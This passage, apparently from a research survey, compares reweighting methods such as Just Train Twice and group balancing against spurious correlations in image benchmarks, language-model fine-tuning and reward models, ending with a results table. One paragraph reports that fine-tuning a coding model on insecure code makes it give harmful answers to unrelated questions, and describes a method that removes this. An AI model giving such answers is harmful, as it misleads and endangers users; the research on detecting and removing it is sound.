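| Eight animals | 63.2% → 72.0% | 75.9% → 76.6% |

Balancing raises the large model's score by more than 12 points on both versions of Spawrious, but by only 3.6 points on Waterbirds, where the large model without balancing does better than the small model with it. Waterbirds has become too easy to show whether large models still need reweighting.

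Balancing slightly lowered accuracy on cats and dogs at both sizes. For the eight animals, the test pictures show each animal in contexts, such as a wall or a rock, that never occur in its training pictures. Balancing barely helped the large model there, which agrees with the results for missing attributes in *Change is Hard*.

#### Language models and reward models

Few studies appear to have tested Just Train Twice or propensity weights in fine-tuning large language models. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three standard fine-tuning methods, one that imitates example answers and two that learn from judgements of which answers are better. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about documents. In each task, a spurious feature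 affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. Performance often, but not always, fell at 90%, and no method was best in every case. The results show that spurious correlations can harm language models, but the study did not test whether reweighting would help.

Fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this with a method that looks for the unwanted factor in the model's internal representation and removes the part of each update that would increase the model's reliance on it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. If every training example carries the unwanted factor, reweighting has no conflicting examples to upweight, so a method that changes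 the updates may be the only option.

Balancing is better suited to reward models. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and its scores then guide the training of a language model. Length is a common spurious attribute. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined three datasets of images and text, where the preferred response was the longer one in 31.5%, 59.8% and 67.8% of pairs, so the direction of the correlation differs between datasets.

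In the dataset where the longer response won 67.8% of pairs, weights of 0.74 for those pairs and 1.55 for the others would remove the link between length and preference. If no pair has responses of equal length, the effective sample size would be 87% of the actual one. This is an easy case compared with Waterbirds, because the correlation is mild and many examples conflict with it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists length-balanced datasets as a remedy, along with penalties on length and models that score length separately from quality.

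Removing the link with length would leave other shortcuts in place. *The Devil Is in the Details* found that reward models that never saw the image still judged responses unreasonably well, partly because bad responses contained recognisable kinds of irrelevant description. Someone would have to identify each of these patterns before computing weights for it. The first model in Just Train Twice might find them without anyone identifying them first, but its errors would also include pairs that the human judges disagreed on or misjudged.

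### Results by type of data

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier results on label noise and weak correlations. Percentages in the last column are worst-group accuracy unless the entry names another measure. Ranges cover results from different studies, which vary mainly because of differences in tuning. The rows differ in several properties of the data at once, so comparing two rows does not show which property caused a difference in results.

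| Data | Strength of the correlation | Conflicting examples in training | Class imbalance | Wrong labels | Group labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95% in both classes | 240, with 56 in the smallest group | 3.3 to 1 | none added | validation | Just Train Twice 86–87%, DFR 93%, ERM 73–86% |
| Waterbirds | same | same | same | none added | training and validation | group subsampling 89%, group DRO 87–91% |
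| Waterbirds | same | same | same | none added | not used | Just Train Twice 63% (settings chosen by average accuracy) or 71% (by worst class), ERM 69% (by worst class) |
| Waterbirds | same | same | same | 10% to 30% | validation | Just Train Twice falls from 57% to 3%, optimal transport weights from 89% to 85% |
| CelebA | 24% of women and 2% of men are blond | 1,387 blond men | 5.7 to 1 | none added | validation | class weighting 83%, Just Train Twice 76–81%, ERM 47–80% |
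| CivilComments | weak | no clear division | 7.8 to 1 | none added | validation | class weighting 68%, Just Train Twice 68–69%, ERM 57–61% |
| MultiNLI | strong, but in only 7% of pairs | 3,513 pairs with negation that are not contradictions | almost none | none added | training and validation | group DRO 78%, group balancing 69–70%, ERM 68% |
| Texts from two sources | 20% and 80% positive | about 20% | none | none added | training and validation | balancing 64–65%, Just Train Twice 58%, ERM 57% (correlation reversed) |
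| Chest X-rays with a link to sex | 95% | 5% | almost none | none added | training | balancing raises AUROC from 46% to 84% (correlation reversed) |
| Small image datasets of Delzer and Bender | 98% | 8 per rare group, with 2 in validation | none | none added | training and validation | unreliable tuning; adding altered pictures works best |
| Men and women, some men with eyeglasses | 10% of men, no women | no women with eyeglasses | none | none added | none | a first model does not single out men with eyeglasses; deleting the hardest examples helps |
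| ImageNetBG and Living17 | attribute values missing from training | none with the new values | none | none added | none | Just Train Twice and class weighting within 1 point of ERM |
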